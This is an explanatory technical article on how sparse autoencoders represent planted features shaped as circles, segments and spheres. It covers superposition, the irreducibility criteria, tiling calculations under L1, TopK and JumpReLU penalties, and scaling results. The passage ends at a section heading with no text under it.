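# What sparse autoencoders learn when the true feature is a circle, a segment or another manifold

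## What does it mean to plant a feature that is not a single direction?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. Each state is a long list of numbers that people can't read, and the autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of a few parts from a large set it has learned. Researchers hope each part will stand for something a person can name. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, have relied heavily on the method since 2023, mostly for language models.

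Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal states. This looks wrong for some features. For instance, certain language models represent the days of the week as a ring, which is not a single direction. It is hard to tell what a sparse autoencoder does with a ring inside a language model, because nobody knows the true features beforehand. Several groups have therefore created artificial data containing rings, line segments or spheres and trained sparse autoencoders on it.

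### Directions and superposition

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation vector. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open language models, $d$ is 4,096. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the vector carries information about, such as the text being in French or a curve in an image bending to the left. Researchers have found it hard to agree on a tighter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and did not insist on any of them.

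They were more definite about how features sit in the vector. They call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction. When feature 1 is present with strength $a_1$ and feature 2 with strength $a_2$, the activation vector is

$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two directions. The feature itself may be a very complicated function of the input. Only the last step, from strengths to vector, is linear. The claim that networks mostly work this way goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis.

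A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more than 4,096 things. It can do so if it accepts directions that are nearly, though not exactly, at right angles, since the number of those grows exponentially with $d$. The price is interference. When one feature is active, every feature with a slightly overlapping direction looks slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues showed when a network pays this price. They took made-up inputs with $n$ features, squeezed them through a layer with fewer than $n$ dimensions, and trained the network to get the original features back:

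$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of feature strengths, $h$ is the compressed version, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Given five features that were always active and only two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on most inputs, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions, because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and it explains why we cannot read the features off the individual coordinates of an activation vector.

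### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the general form in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

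Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent and changes with the input. Each latent also has a decoder direction, the matching column of $W_d$, which is the same for all inputs. The decoder directions make up the dictionary, and the number of directions is the dictionary's width, usually several times $d$. So $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of dictionary directions plus a constant shift $b_d$.

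Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes latent activity, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. Without it, nothing in the loss would favor using few latents at a time. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is ReLU and $S(f)$ is the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. Researchers usually also fix the decoder directions at length one, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

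The L1 penalty is known to shrink activations, even when the dictionary contains the exact feature direction. Suppose $x$ is exactly $a$ times one dictionary direction and only that latent fires, with activation $f$. The loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the activation is 0.95 instead of 1.

Two popular variants avoid this. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter chooses $k$, the sparsity budget, before training. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaving activations above the threshold unchanged and setting those below it to zero. Its penalty depends on the number of active latents, not the sum of their activations.

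In all the usual versions, a latent's activation is zero or positive, so a latent describes a ray, or half-line. A ray suits a feature that is a direction with a strength. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at Conjecture, checked this case early on, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues printed alongside their paper. They generated data from sparse combinations of directions they had chosen, trained a one-layer autoencoder on it with an L1 penalty, and found that it learned almost identical directions.

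### Features with a shape

The hours of the day form a cycle with no first or last hour, since 23:00 is close to midnight and midnight is close to 01:00, but a strength along one direction has a low end and a high end. A network that needs to keep 23:00 close to 01:00 would do better to store the hour as an angle $\theta$, at the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ in some plane of its activation space. As the hour changes, the point moves round a circle.

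A feature manifold is the set of all points that one feature can take, when that set is low-dimensional and possibly curved. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters needed to specify a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two dimensions, which differ for most curved shapes.

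| Shape | Point for a given position | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment centred on the origin | $t$, between $-L$ and $L$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Sphere | $(r\sin\varphi\cos\theta,\ r\sin\varphi\sin\theta,\ r\cos\varphi)$ | 2 | 3 |

A helix also has intrinsic dimension 1, but it winds through three dimensions. The difference between intrinsic and embedding dimension matters because a dictionary can represent a shape in two ways. It can use enough directions to span the flat space around the shape, so the number of latents depends on the embedding dimension. A circle takes two, or a few more because activations cannot be negative. The dictionary can also cover the shape with latents that each respond to a small patch, and the number of patches then depends on the intrinsic dimension and the patch width. Halving the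 width doubles the number of patches on a circle and roughly quadruples it on a sphere.

The centred segment has one dimension on both counts in the table, but it is not a direction in the sense that a sparse autoencoder needs. Its values run from $-L$ to $L$ and a latent's activation cannot be negative, so without a shift, one latent covers at most half of the segment. The autoencoder can use two latents that point in opposite directions and never fire together, or it can use the shift $b_d$ to move the starting point to one end and cover the whole segment with one latent. Counting latents would give two features in the first case and one in the second, for the same data.

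A feature can also vary in how strongly it is present. If the hour of the day is clear in some texts and only faintly implied in others, the points lie at different distances from the origin, and the circle thickens into a band or a filled disc. This radial variation raises the intrinsic dimension from 1 to 2 but does not change the embedding dimension.

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. To call a feature in a real network a manifold is to claim a little more than anyone has shown. Bhalla and colleagues use the strict meaning as a working assumption and admit that, for such networks, the word is partly a convention and partly a hope.

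### When do two dimensions make one feature?

One could object that a circle lies in a plane with two axes, so the network just has two ordinary features, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, each with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues remarked that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Without a rule for when a feature can be split, "this feature is a circle" and "these are two features" would be two descriptions of the same data.

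Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, supplied such a rule. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a point in $d_f$ dimensions to each input on which the feature is active. Running over all the inputs gives a cloud of points, that is, a probability distribution. One may now shift the cloud and rotate it freely, and then cut the coordinates into two groups $a$ and $b$:

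$$Rf + c = (a, b)$$

with $R$ a rotation and $c$ a shift. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and cut makes at least one of two things true.

- The cloud is separable: $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The two groups are statistically independent, so that knowing $a$ tells one nothing about $b$.
- The cloud is a mixture: $p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b)$ for some $w$ strictly between 0 and 1. For a share $w$ of the inputs, $b$ sits at exactly zero and only $a$ varies; on the remaining inputs the points follow some other distribution $q$, and the two parts of the cloud do not overlap.

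A feature is irreducible if no choice of split shows it to be separable or a mixture, and it then makes sense to treat it as one thing with several dimensions. A separable feature combines independent features that occur together. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example, since they consider the two to be independent facts. A mixture combines features that never occur together. Their example is the breed of a dog with one coordinate per breed, since a poodle is not also a beagle.

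The circle passes both tests. If $\theta$ is uniform, the coordinates $a = \cos\theta$ and $b = \sin\theta$ are uncorrelated but not independent, because $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ means that $a$ fixes $b$ up to its sign. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so the coordinates are dependent in every rotated basis. The circle is not a mixture either, because that would require a straight line containing a positive share of the points, and a line meets a circle in at most two points, which have probability zero. The same reasoning works for the sphere, with a plane in place of the line. The segment has only one coordinate, so it has no separate coordinates to split apart.

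A uniformly filled square is reducible into its two sides, but a uniformly filled disc is not reducible. A cloud of points with a uniform angle and just the right spread of radii is a two-dimensional Gaussian, which Engels and colleagues point out is always separable. A circular feature with that radial variation is therefore reducible even though every point still has a meaningful angle, because the rule depends on how the points are distributed and not on what the variable means.

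By the letter of the definition, a circle that the data visits at only seven exact points is reducible too, since a line through two of the points holds two-sevenths of the probability. Real data is noisy in any case, and Engels and colleagues soften both conditions into scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells about another, and it is zero when they are independent. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band around some line:

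$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

For two-dimensional clouds, the paper computes the separability index by stepping through 1,000 rotation angles and the mixture index by using gradient descent to find the best band. In two synthetic checks, the best band contained 63.96% of the points in one cloud, which marks it as a probable mixture, and 17.84% of the points in the other. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. How high and how low is a matter of judgement, and the paper calls the resulting degree of reducibility "possibly subjective".

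The larger weakness is that the rule uses only statistics and ignores whether the network uses the two dimensions together when it computes something. The verdict can also change with the collection of texts. For example, cities are not spread evenly over the globe, so latitude and longitude are surely not independent on a realistic list of places, and the strict rule might well classify them as a single feature. These are not problems for planted data, because the experimenter chooses the distribution and can work out on paper whether it is reducible.

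With the rule in hand, Engels and colleagues rewrite the superposition hypothesis. In the old version the activation vector is a sum of strengths times directions. In the new one it is

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where each $f_i$ is a short list of numbers (two for a circle) and each $V_i$ is a matrix that places that list in the $d$-dimensional activation space. The subspaces of different features must be nearly at right angles, meaning that no unit vector in one has a dot product above a small $\delta$ with a unit vector in another. They also show that such subspaces are plentiful. The guaranteed number still grows exponentially with $d$, although the exponent shrinks with the square of the largest feature dimension, so two-dimensional features have about a quarter of the exponent of one-dimensional ones. That is a lower bound, and their upper bound is far above it. If the truth lies near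 the lower one, a network has a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as it can.

### The recipe for planted data

The new hypothesis also describes how to make test data with planted features, meaning features that the experimenter puts there on purpose. Bhalla and colleagues give the most complete version of this method, which they used for a benchmark of 48 manifolds.

1. Pick the shapes, and a rule for choosing positions on each. They choose positions uniformly at random.
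2. Centre each shape on the origin and rescale it so that its root-mean-square distance from the origin is 1. Without this step a large spiral would dominate the reconstruction error, and the autoencoder could ignore a small circle as if it were noise. The rescaling is the same in every direction, so it leaves angles and proportions alone.
3. Place each shape in the $d$-dimensional space with a random orthonormal matrix $V_i$, whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. This turns the shape to a random orientation and does not stretch it.
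4. For each sample, switch on a few of the shapes at random. In their data 4 out of 48 are on at a time, in 128 dimensions.
5. Draw a position on each active shape, add up the contributions, and add a little noise.

In symbols, with $S$ the set of active shapes, $\gamma_i(\theta_i)$ the chosen point on shape $i$ and $\varepsilon$ the noise,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \gamma_i(\theta_i)\,V_i + \varepsilon$$

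The matrix is on the right because points on each shape are written as row vectors. If every shape is a ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the embedding dimensions of all the shapes add up to more than $d$.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, we plant a circle, a centred segment and a sphere in a four-dimensional space. Their embedding dimensions are 2, 1 and 3, which add up to 6, so the subspaces they span cannot all be orthogonal to one another. The circle lies in the plane of $v_1 = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ and $v_2 = (0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5)$, and the segment lies along $u = (0.6,\ 0,\ -0.8,\ 0)$. We consider one sample, in which the circle and the segment are on and the sphere is off.

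The circle's angle comes out at 60°, so its point is $0.5\,v_1 + 0.866\,v_2 = (0.683,\ -0.183,\ 0.683,\ -0.183)$. The segment's position comes out at $-0.8$, which contributes $-0.8\,u = (-0.48,\ 0,\ 0.64,\ 0)$. The sphere contributes nothing. The sum is $(0.203,\ -0.183,\ 1.323,\ -0.183)$, and after some noise the sample reads

$$x = (0.207,\ -0.194,\ 1.330,\ -0.181)$$

The sparse autoencoder receives only these four numbers. The experimenter also knows which shapes are active, the 60°, the $-0.8$ and the two separate contributions. Even someone who knew the circle's plane would get the angle slightly wrong. The dot products of $x$ with $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 0.58 and 0.96, which give an angle of about 59° and a radius of about 1.12 instead of the true 60° and 1. Most of that error is interference from the segment, because $u$ is not quite at right angles to the plane.

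*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) places each data point on a single manifold instead of adding several shapes together. One of its datasets spreads 500,000 points over three flat 4-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. A harder one has four curved manifolds, made by passing random noise through small neural networks, with dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10 in a 100-dimensional space. The average number of active latents on a manifold should match its dimension, so the result is easy to check. But the test leaves out the difficulty in the worked sample above, where the autoencoder has to separate two contributions before it can get either of them right.

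Researchers plant features because real features come with no ground truth, as Elhage and colleagues point out. After their success with planted directions, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained the same kind of autoencoder on activations from a small language model and got inconclusive results. They suspected that their autoencoders were too small or had not been trained for long enough, but without ground truth they could not check. Bhalla and colleagues stress that an autoencoder can reproduce a curved shape accurately while scattering it over many latents that make no sense individually, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to show what it has learned. With planted data, the experimenter can check which latents fire when the circle is active, whether they fire for anything else, and whether those latents alone rebuild the circle's contribution.

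The benchmark's shapes are equally common and appear independently of each other, and every position on a shape is equally likely. Some real concepts are thousands of times rarer than others, and many occur together. Bhalla and colleagues state that they do not claim neural networks satisfy their model. A planted test can therefore show that a method fails even under favorable conditions, or which conditions make it succeed, but not that the same conditions hold in a language model.

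### A circle of features, May 2023

An early planted circle in this line of work came from a question about vision networks and did not involve dictionaries. A network could represent the orientation of a curve with one neuron whose activation is the angle, or with two neurons for its sine and cosine. Earlier researchers had instead found around ten neurons in a vision network that each respond to curves in one range of orientations. In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked whether networks should always be expected to split a continuous variable into pieces like this, and why.

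They reused the compress-and-recover network of Elhage and colleagues and changed its inputs. Instead of independent features, they placed a large number of features at equal spacing around a circle. To make one data point they picked a random angle $\theta$ and a random magnitude $m$, and the feature at angle $\phi$ then took the value

$$x_\phi = m\cos\!\left(\frac{\phi - \theta}{\ell}\right) \quad \text{if } \frac{|\phi-\theta|}{\ell} \le \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

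The length scale $\ell$ sets how close to $\theta$ a feature must be to be active. Suppose there are 100 features, 3.6° apart. With $\ell = 1$, every feature within 90° of $\theta$ is active, which is about 50 of them. With $\ell = 0.1$, only those within 9° are active, which is about 5. Two angles 20° apart produce nearly the same input when $\ell = 1$, but they have no active features in common when $\ell = 0.1$, so a network that confused them would get every active feature wrong. The length scale therefore controls how finely the network has to distinguish positions on the circle. The magnitude $m$ already gives this first version radial variation.

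Olah and Batson then varied $\ell$ and looked at how the trained network arranged the features in its compressed layer. They call the result "emergent discretization", in which a continuous family of features ends up as a set of separate units although nothing in the data marks where one unit should stop and the next begin. They speculated that this may be what people mean by "features". If so, the discrete features that interpretability researchers look for would partly be a product of how networks store continuous things.

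The evidence for that is thin. Olah and Batson call their results extremely preliminary, and their note appeared in a collection that readers are asked to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They also warn that they had seen hints that the discretization at the smallest length scale was an optimisation failure, meaning that training had got stuck in a poor solution when a better, perhaps smoother, one existed. A pattern caused by bad training would be little evidence of what networks ought to do with a circle.

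The network that Olah and Batson trained in the note is a miniature stand-in for the network under study, not a sparse autoencoder. It squeezes many features into a few dimensions and expands them again, with no sparsity penalty. A sparse autoencoder starts from the few dimensions and expands them into many latents, which are meant to recover the original features. A network might break up a circle when it stores one, and a dictionary might break up a circle that is perfectly smooth in the data. These are separate problems, and both could occur with the same language model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath studied the second with dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents on a plain circle, where each latent fired on one arc.

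## What does a sparse autoencoder learn from one circle?

In the simplest planted test, every activation is a point on the unit circle in a plane, so the autoencoder receives two numbers per input and no other feature interferes. Engels and colleagues ran this test with 2 and 10 latents, and Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ran it with 4, 8 and 24. In every autoencoder with more than two latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle and each latent responded to only part of it. Neither paper derives how much this arrangement lowers the training loss. One can calculate the reduction by hand for a circle, and it depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity.

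### Two latents and ten latents

Engels and colleagues drew points uniformly from the circle. They set the sparsity penalty to $\lambda = 0.1$ and trained for 20,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001 after 1,000 warm-up steps. Their encoder subtracts the decoder's constant shift $b_d$ before it does anything else:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

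With two latents, the autoencoder needs that shift. Activations cannot be negative, so two directions on their own reach only the wedge between them, and no wedge with its tip at the origin contains a whole circle. The trained autoencoder used the shift to move the tip. One solution of this type has directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, shift $b_d = (-1,-1)$, and activations $f_1 = 1+\cos\theta$ and $f_2 = 1+\sin\theta$. The reconstruction is then exactly $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Each activation is zero at only one angle, so both latents are active on practically every input.

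With ten latents, the learned shift was close to zero. The ten directions were closely spaced around the whole circle, and only some of the latents were active on each input. Engels and colleagues conclude that there is no natural or canonical choice of directions once there are several latents. This follows from the circle's symmetry, since rotating all ten directions by the same angle does not change the loss. Ten evenly spaced directions are 36° apart, so the first one can lie anywhere in a 36° range, and the random starting weights determine where it ends up. Two training runs on identical data could therefore learn dictionaries with no directions in common. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why autoencoders trained twice on the same network often learn different features.

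### Arcs

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU autoencoders of several sizes on a circle, using an L1 penalty. With more latents, the decoder directions crowd together and each latent fires on a shorter arc of the circle. The total loss drops slightly, and the circle can take up dozens of latents before the loss levels off. The concern is that these latents might otherwise have represented rarer features. The paper lists training settings only for its later experiments, and the size of the drop depends on $\lambda$, so the curve is better evidence that the loss falls than of how much it falls.

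The arcs have a simple explanation. A ReLU latent with encoder weights $w$ and bias $b$ is active when $w\cdot x + b > 0$. On the unit circle, $w \cdot x = |w|\cos(\theta - \phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle at which $w$ points, so the latent is active when

$$\cos(\theta - \phi) > -b/|w|$$

A ReLU latent is active on one unbroken arc centered at $\phi$. When the bias $b$ is 0, the arc covers half the circle, and a negative bias shortens it, so a ReLU autoencoder has to learn negative biases to tile a circle finely. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states more generally that a ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary.

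TopK autoencoders differ because whether a latent fires depends on the scores of the other latents. The same paper notes that the region where a TopK latent fires can consist of several separate pieces. As an invented example, take a circle with $k=2$. Latent B points at 0° with encoder weights of length 1, and latents C and D point at 40° and −40° with encoder weights of length 2. At 0°, C and D both score 1.53 and B scores 1, so B is off. Beyond 22.5° in either direction, C or D falls below B, and B fires until 90°. B therefore fires on two separate arcs and is silent on the arc between them, which is centered on B's own direction.

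*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) generalizes from such regions, arguing that if we want each latent to stand for one concept, the shape of the region where a latent can fire amounts to an assumption about the shape of concepts.

### Why more latents lower an L1 loss

The next few paragraphs are a calculation and not an experimental result. Take $n$ decoder directions of length one, evenly spaced at an angle $\delta = 2\pi/n$, with no shift. Suppose a point lies at angle $\theta$ past one direction, so that it is $\delta - \theta$ short of the next. The cheapest exact reconstruction uses these two neighbors, with activations

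$$a = \frac{\sin(\delta - \theta)}{\sin\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\delta}, \qquad a + b = \frac{\cos(\theta - \delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)}$$

The L1 penalty is $\lambda$ times $a+b$. Averaging $a + b$ over all positions between the two directions gives

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

For example, a point at 20° can be reconstructed from the two latents on either side of it. With four latents, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the activations are 0.940 and 0.342, which add up to 1.282. With eight latents, the two nearest are at 0° and 45°, and their activations of 0.598 and 0.484 add up to 1.081. With 24 latents, the two nearest are at 15° and 30°, and their activations of 0.671 and 0.337 add up to 1.008. The sum falls because the parts of the two latents perpendicular to the point's direction cancel but still add to the penalty, and those parts shrink as the latents get closer to the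 point.

| Latents | Mean sum of activations | Penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with a shift | 2 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 1.034 | 0.103 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.101 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.100 |

The sum can never fall below 1, because arrows of total length less than 1 cannot reach a point at distance 1. The excess over 1 shrinks roughly as $3.3/n^2$, so doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of it. Going from 4 latents to 24 removes about 98% of the excess. This agrees with the slight improvement that Michaud, Gorton and McGrath saw, and with a curve that flattens after a few dozen latents.

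At most two latents are active on any input, whether the dictionary has 4 latents or 24. Adding latents reduces the total size of the activations but not the number of active latents. Engels and colleagues argue that a dictionary will probably learn many directions instead of two latents that span the circle, because those two would both have to be active on nearly every input and the sparsity penalty discourages this. They write the penalty as a count of active latents, although they relax it in practice. But a dictionary with many directions also needs two active latents to reconstruct almost every angle exactly, so the count alone does not favor it. Their conclusion still holds if the penalty depends on the size of the activations, or if the autoencoder can accept some error in order to use only one latent.

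The table's values are for the best possible code, which a one-layer encoder cannot always produce. In that code, a latent's activation at an angle $u$ from its own direction is $\sin(\delta - |u|)/\sin\delta$, which has a sharp peak at $u = 0$ for 8 or 24 latents. When active, a ReLU latent can only compute a constant plus a cosine, which is rounded at the top. The two formulas agree only at $n = 4$, where the first reduces to $\cos u$. With 8 or 24 latents, the trained autoencoder has to approximate the sharp peaks with rounded, overlapping activations, and more than two latents may well be active at some angles.

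The shortfall between the best sparse code and the encoder's code is called the amortization gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no single-layer encoder can recover every sparse code when there are more latents than input dimensions. This is a worst-case result, and an encoder can do better on typical inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes the same point about the restricted encoders in standard autoencoders. On the circle, the gap makes the gain from extra latents somewhat smaller than the table suggests, but probably doesn't eliminate the gain.

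The L1 penalty also shrinks the reconstructed circle slightly, which lowers the total loss a little at every $n$ without changing the ordering. The calculation assumes that all points are the same distance from the origin, and radial variation changes the outcome substantially.

### A fixed budget

A TopK autoencoder has no penalty on the size of its activations, so the gain calculated above disappears, and whether tiling helps depends on $k$. Neither single-circle experiment used a TopK autoencoder, so what follows is again a calculation.

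With $k=1$, the best the autoencoder can do is to use the nearest direction. If that direction is at an angle $u$ from the point, the best activation is $\cos u$ and the squared error is $\sin^2 u$. The mean over the circle is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}$$

This comes to about 0.18 for 4 latents, 0.050 for 8 and 0.006 for 24. A one-layer encoder can achieve these values exactly if its weights equal the decoder directions, since the largest activation then belongs to the nearest direction. The reconstruction consists of $n$ short dashes pointing outward from the origin, rather than a circle, because each latent can only vary the distance along its own ray. With a budget of one, every extra latent therefore improves the reconstruction, by much more than under the L1 penalty.

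With $k = 2$, four latents at right angles reconstruct the circle exactly. Their activations are $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $-\cos\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$, and the reconstruction needs only the two largest. Spreading eight latents evenly would increase the error, because the two largest activations would then belong to neighbors and would need sharp peaks that the encoder cannot compute. The error should therefore be lowest when the spare latents are inactive.

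The penalty in a JumpReLU autoencoder counts active latents. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the loss for each one. Using one latent then gives a lower loss than using two wherever the error $\sin^2 u$ is below 0.1, which is true within about 18° of the latent's direction. Ten evenly spaced latents put every point within 18° of one of them. The average loss is then about 0.13, compared with 0.20 for an exact reconstruction with two active latents, and more latents would bring it down toward 0.10. So this penalty also favors tiling, as long as the penalty per active latent is large enough to outweigh some reconstruction error.

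Two separate pressures can lead a sparse autoencoder to tile a hollow circle. A penalty on the total size of the activations is a weak pressure, and it has little further effect beyond a dozen or two latents. A limit or penalty that favors using fewer active latents than the embedding dimension can be a strong one. Neither applies if the budget of active latents covers the embedding dimension and activation size is not penalized. A circle that shares its budget with many other features has no fixed $k$ of its own, so this is only a starting point for such data.

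A theorem by Bhalla and colleagues gives sufficient conditions for the opposite outcome, in which a small fixed group of latents captures a manifold. One condition is that no two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than $1/(2k-1)$, where the overlap is the absolute value of the dot product and $k$ is here the dimension of the manifold's flat subspace. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the limit is $1/3$. But any three directions in one plane include two whose lines are at most 60° apart, so their overlap is at least $1/2$. The theorem therefore covers a circle only if exactly two latents lie in its plane. It also assumes an idealized search for the best code instead of a trained encoder. It neither guarantees nor rules out capture by the four latents at right angles.

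### What one latent suggests about the circle

Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting inputs on which it fires and looking for what they have in common. Suppose the circle encodes the hour of the day, with midnight at 0° and 6:00 at 90°. A researcher could not learn from any single latent in the dictionaries above that the hour is one cyclic variable.

In the two-latent solution, one latent is strongest at midnight and falls to zero at noon, and the other is strongest at 6:00 and falls to zero at 18:00. A researcher would probably report two graded properties, such as "night" and "morning", that are almost always present. The researcher could easily miss that the two activations always satisfy $(f_1 - 1)^2 + (f_2 - 1)^2 = 1$.

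A researcher labeling four latents at right angles would probably report four features: night, morning, midday and evening. Each fires for twelve hours of the day. Night and midday never fire together, so they would look like two exclusive categories, although they are the two ends of one axis. With 24 latents, the researcher would report 24 features, one for each hour or so. Every label would be accurate, but there would be 24 only because the researcher chose that width, and another training run might move all the boundaries by half an hour. If the autoencoder was a TopK with $k=1$, each latent's activation would stay between 0.991 and 1 whenever it fired, so the latents would look like on/off switches with sharp boundaries, although time of day is continuous.

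Latent B is more misleading because it fires on two arcs. On the clock, it is active from 1:30 to 6:00 and from 18:00 to 22:30, but not at midnight. A researcher who saw only the examples that activate it would look for something early morning and evening have in common, and might well find something. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects directions in isolation may hallucinate a spurious meaning in this way.

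### Segments

A segment has no curvature, but what the autoencoder learns from it still depends on where it lies relative to the origin and whether the feature is always present. If a single segment were present on every input, the shift $b_d$ could move the origin to the segment's midpoint, which would lower the L1 penalty. The segment's original position would then not matter. So suppose that the feature is absent from most inputs and that the shift stays near zero, as it must for absent features to add nothing to the loss.

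One latent exactly represents a segment that starts at the origin, because the segment is part of a ray. A researcher who examined that latent would correctly report one graded feature.

A sparse autoencoder could represent a segment centred on the origin, running from $-L$ to $L$, with two opposite latents or with one latent and a shift. More latents would not help, since the line has only two directions. If positions are drawn uniformly, the mean activation is $L/2$ for the pair and $L$ for the single latent. The single latent would also have to fire at strength $L$ on every input from which the feature is absent, to cancel the shift. So the autoencoder should learn two latents, and a researcher would report two features that never occur together. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an informal account of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, describes a latent in a real language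 model labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the other end of the same temperature manifold, with a label about extreme heat. Goodfire comments that such labels may be accurate locally but miss the global structure. These two latents don't show that the temperature segment passes through the origin, because a segment displaced from the origin would also have latents at its ends.

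A displaced segment is one whose line misses the origin, such as the points $(1, t)$ with $t$ between −1 and 1. Seen from the origin, these points cover angles from −45° to 45°, like a quarter of a circle. Two latents that point at the ends reconstruct every point exactly, and their activations always add up to 1.41. A third latent in the middle lowers the mean sum to 1.21, and with unlimited latents it falls to 1.15. Under an L1 penalty, the segment can therefore be tiled for the same reason as the circle. It can also be tiled with $k = 1$, but with $k = 2$ the two end latents suffice. A researcher looking at a tiled temperature segment would report separate features for freezing, mild and hot weather and could take them for categories that the network distinguishes.

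The planted segments in the benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues are all of the centred kind.

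## When does adding latents to a manifold stop helping?

On a plain circle, extra latents lower the training loss until the dictionary has a few dozen. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* repeats the measurement on spheres of different dimensions. On high-dimensional spheres of fixed radius, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points' distances from the origin varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per embedding dimension.

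Michaud, Gorton and McGrath summarize each case with a curve $L(n)$, the training loss that an autoencoder with $n$ latents reaches on a single manifold. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 weight of 0.1, and also JumpReLU autoencoders, all for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points with a learning rate of 0.001.

### Spheres of fixed radius

On hollow spheres, where all points lie at distance 1 from the origin, the loss falls gradually as latents are added, and on the higher-dimensional ones it is still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss between 100 and 10,000 latents falls roughly as $n^{-0.05}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary removes about 3.4% of the loss and going from 100 latents to 10,000 removes about 21%.

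A short calculation suggests why such a sphere can take up so many more latents than a circle. The main alternative to tiling is a signed basis, which has two opposite latents for each axis of the flat space around the manifold. A signed basis reconstructs every point exactly, but its activations add up to more than 1 on average, and the excess grows with the dimension. Very fine tiling would bring the sum down to 1 in any dimension, so it reduces the sum more for a high-dimensional sphere, but it also needs far more latents. The last column of the table gives the number of patches needed to cover the sphere, calculated by comparing areas, when each patch reaches 20° from its centre.

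| Embedding dimension | Latents in a signed basis | Mean sum of activations, signed basis | Patches of 20° needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (circle) | 4 | 1.27 | 9 |
| 3 (ordinary sphere) | 6 | 1.50 | at least 34 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.33 | about 12,000 or more |

In eight dimensions, tiling could remove more than half of the penalty, but 10,000 latents are too few to put one within 20° of every point. The loss therefore falls slowly as latents are added.

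### Points at varying distances

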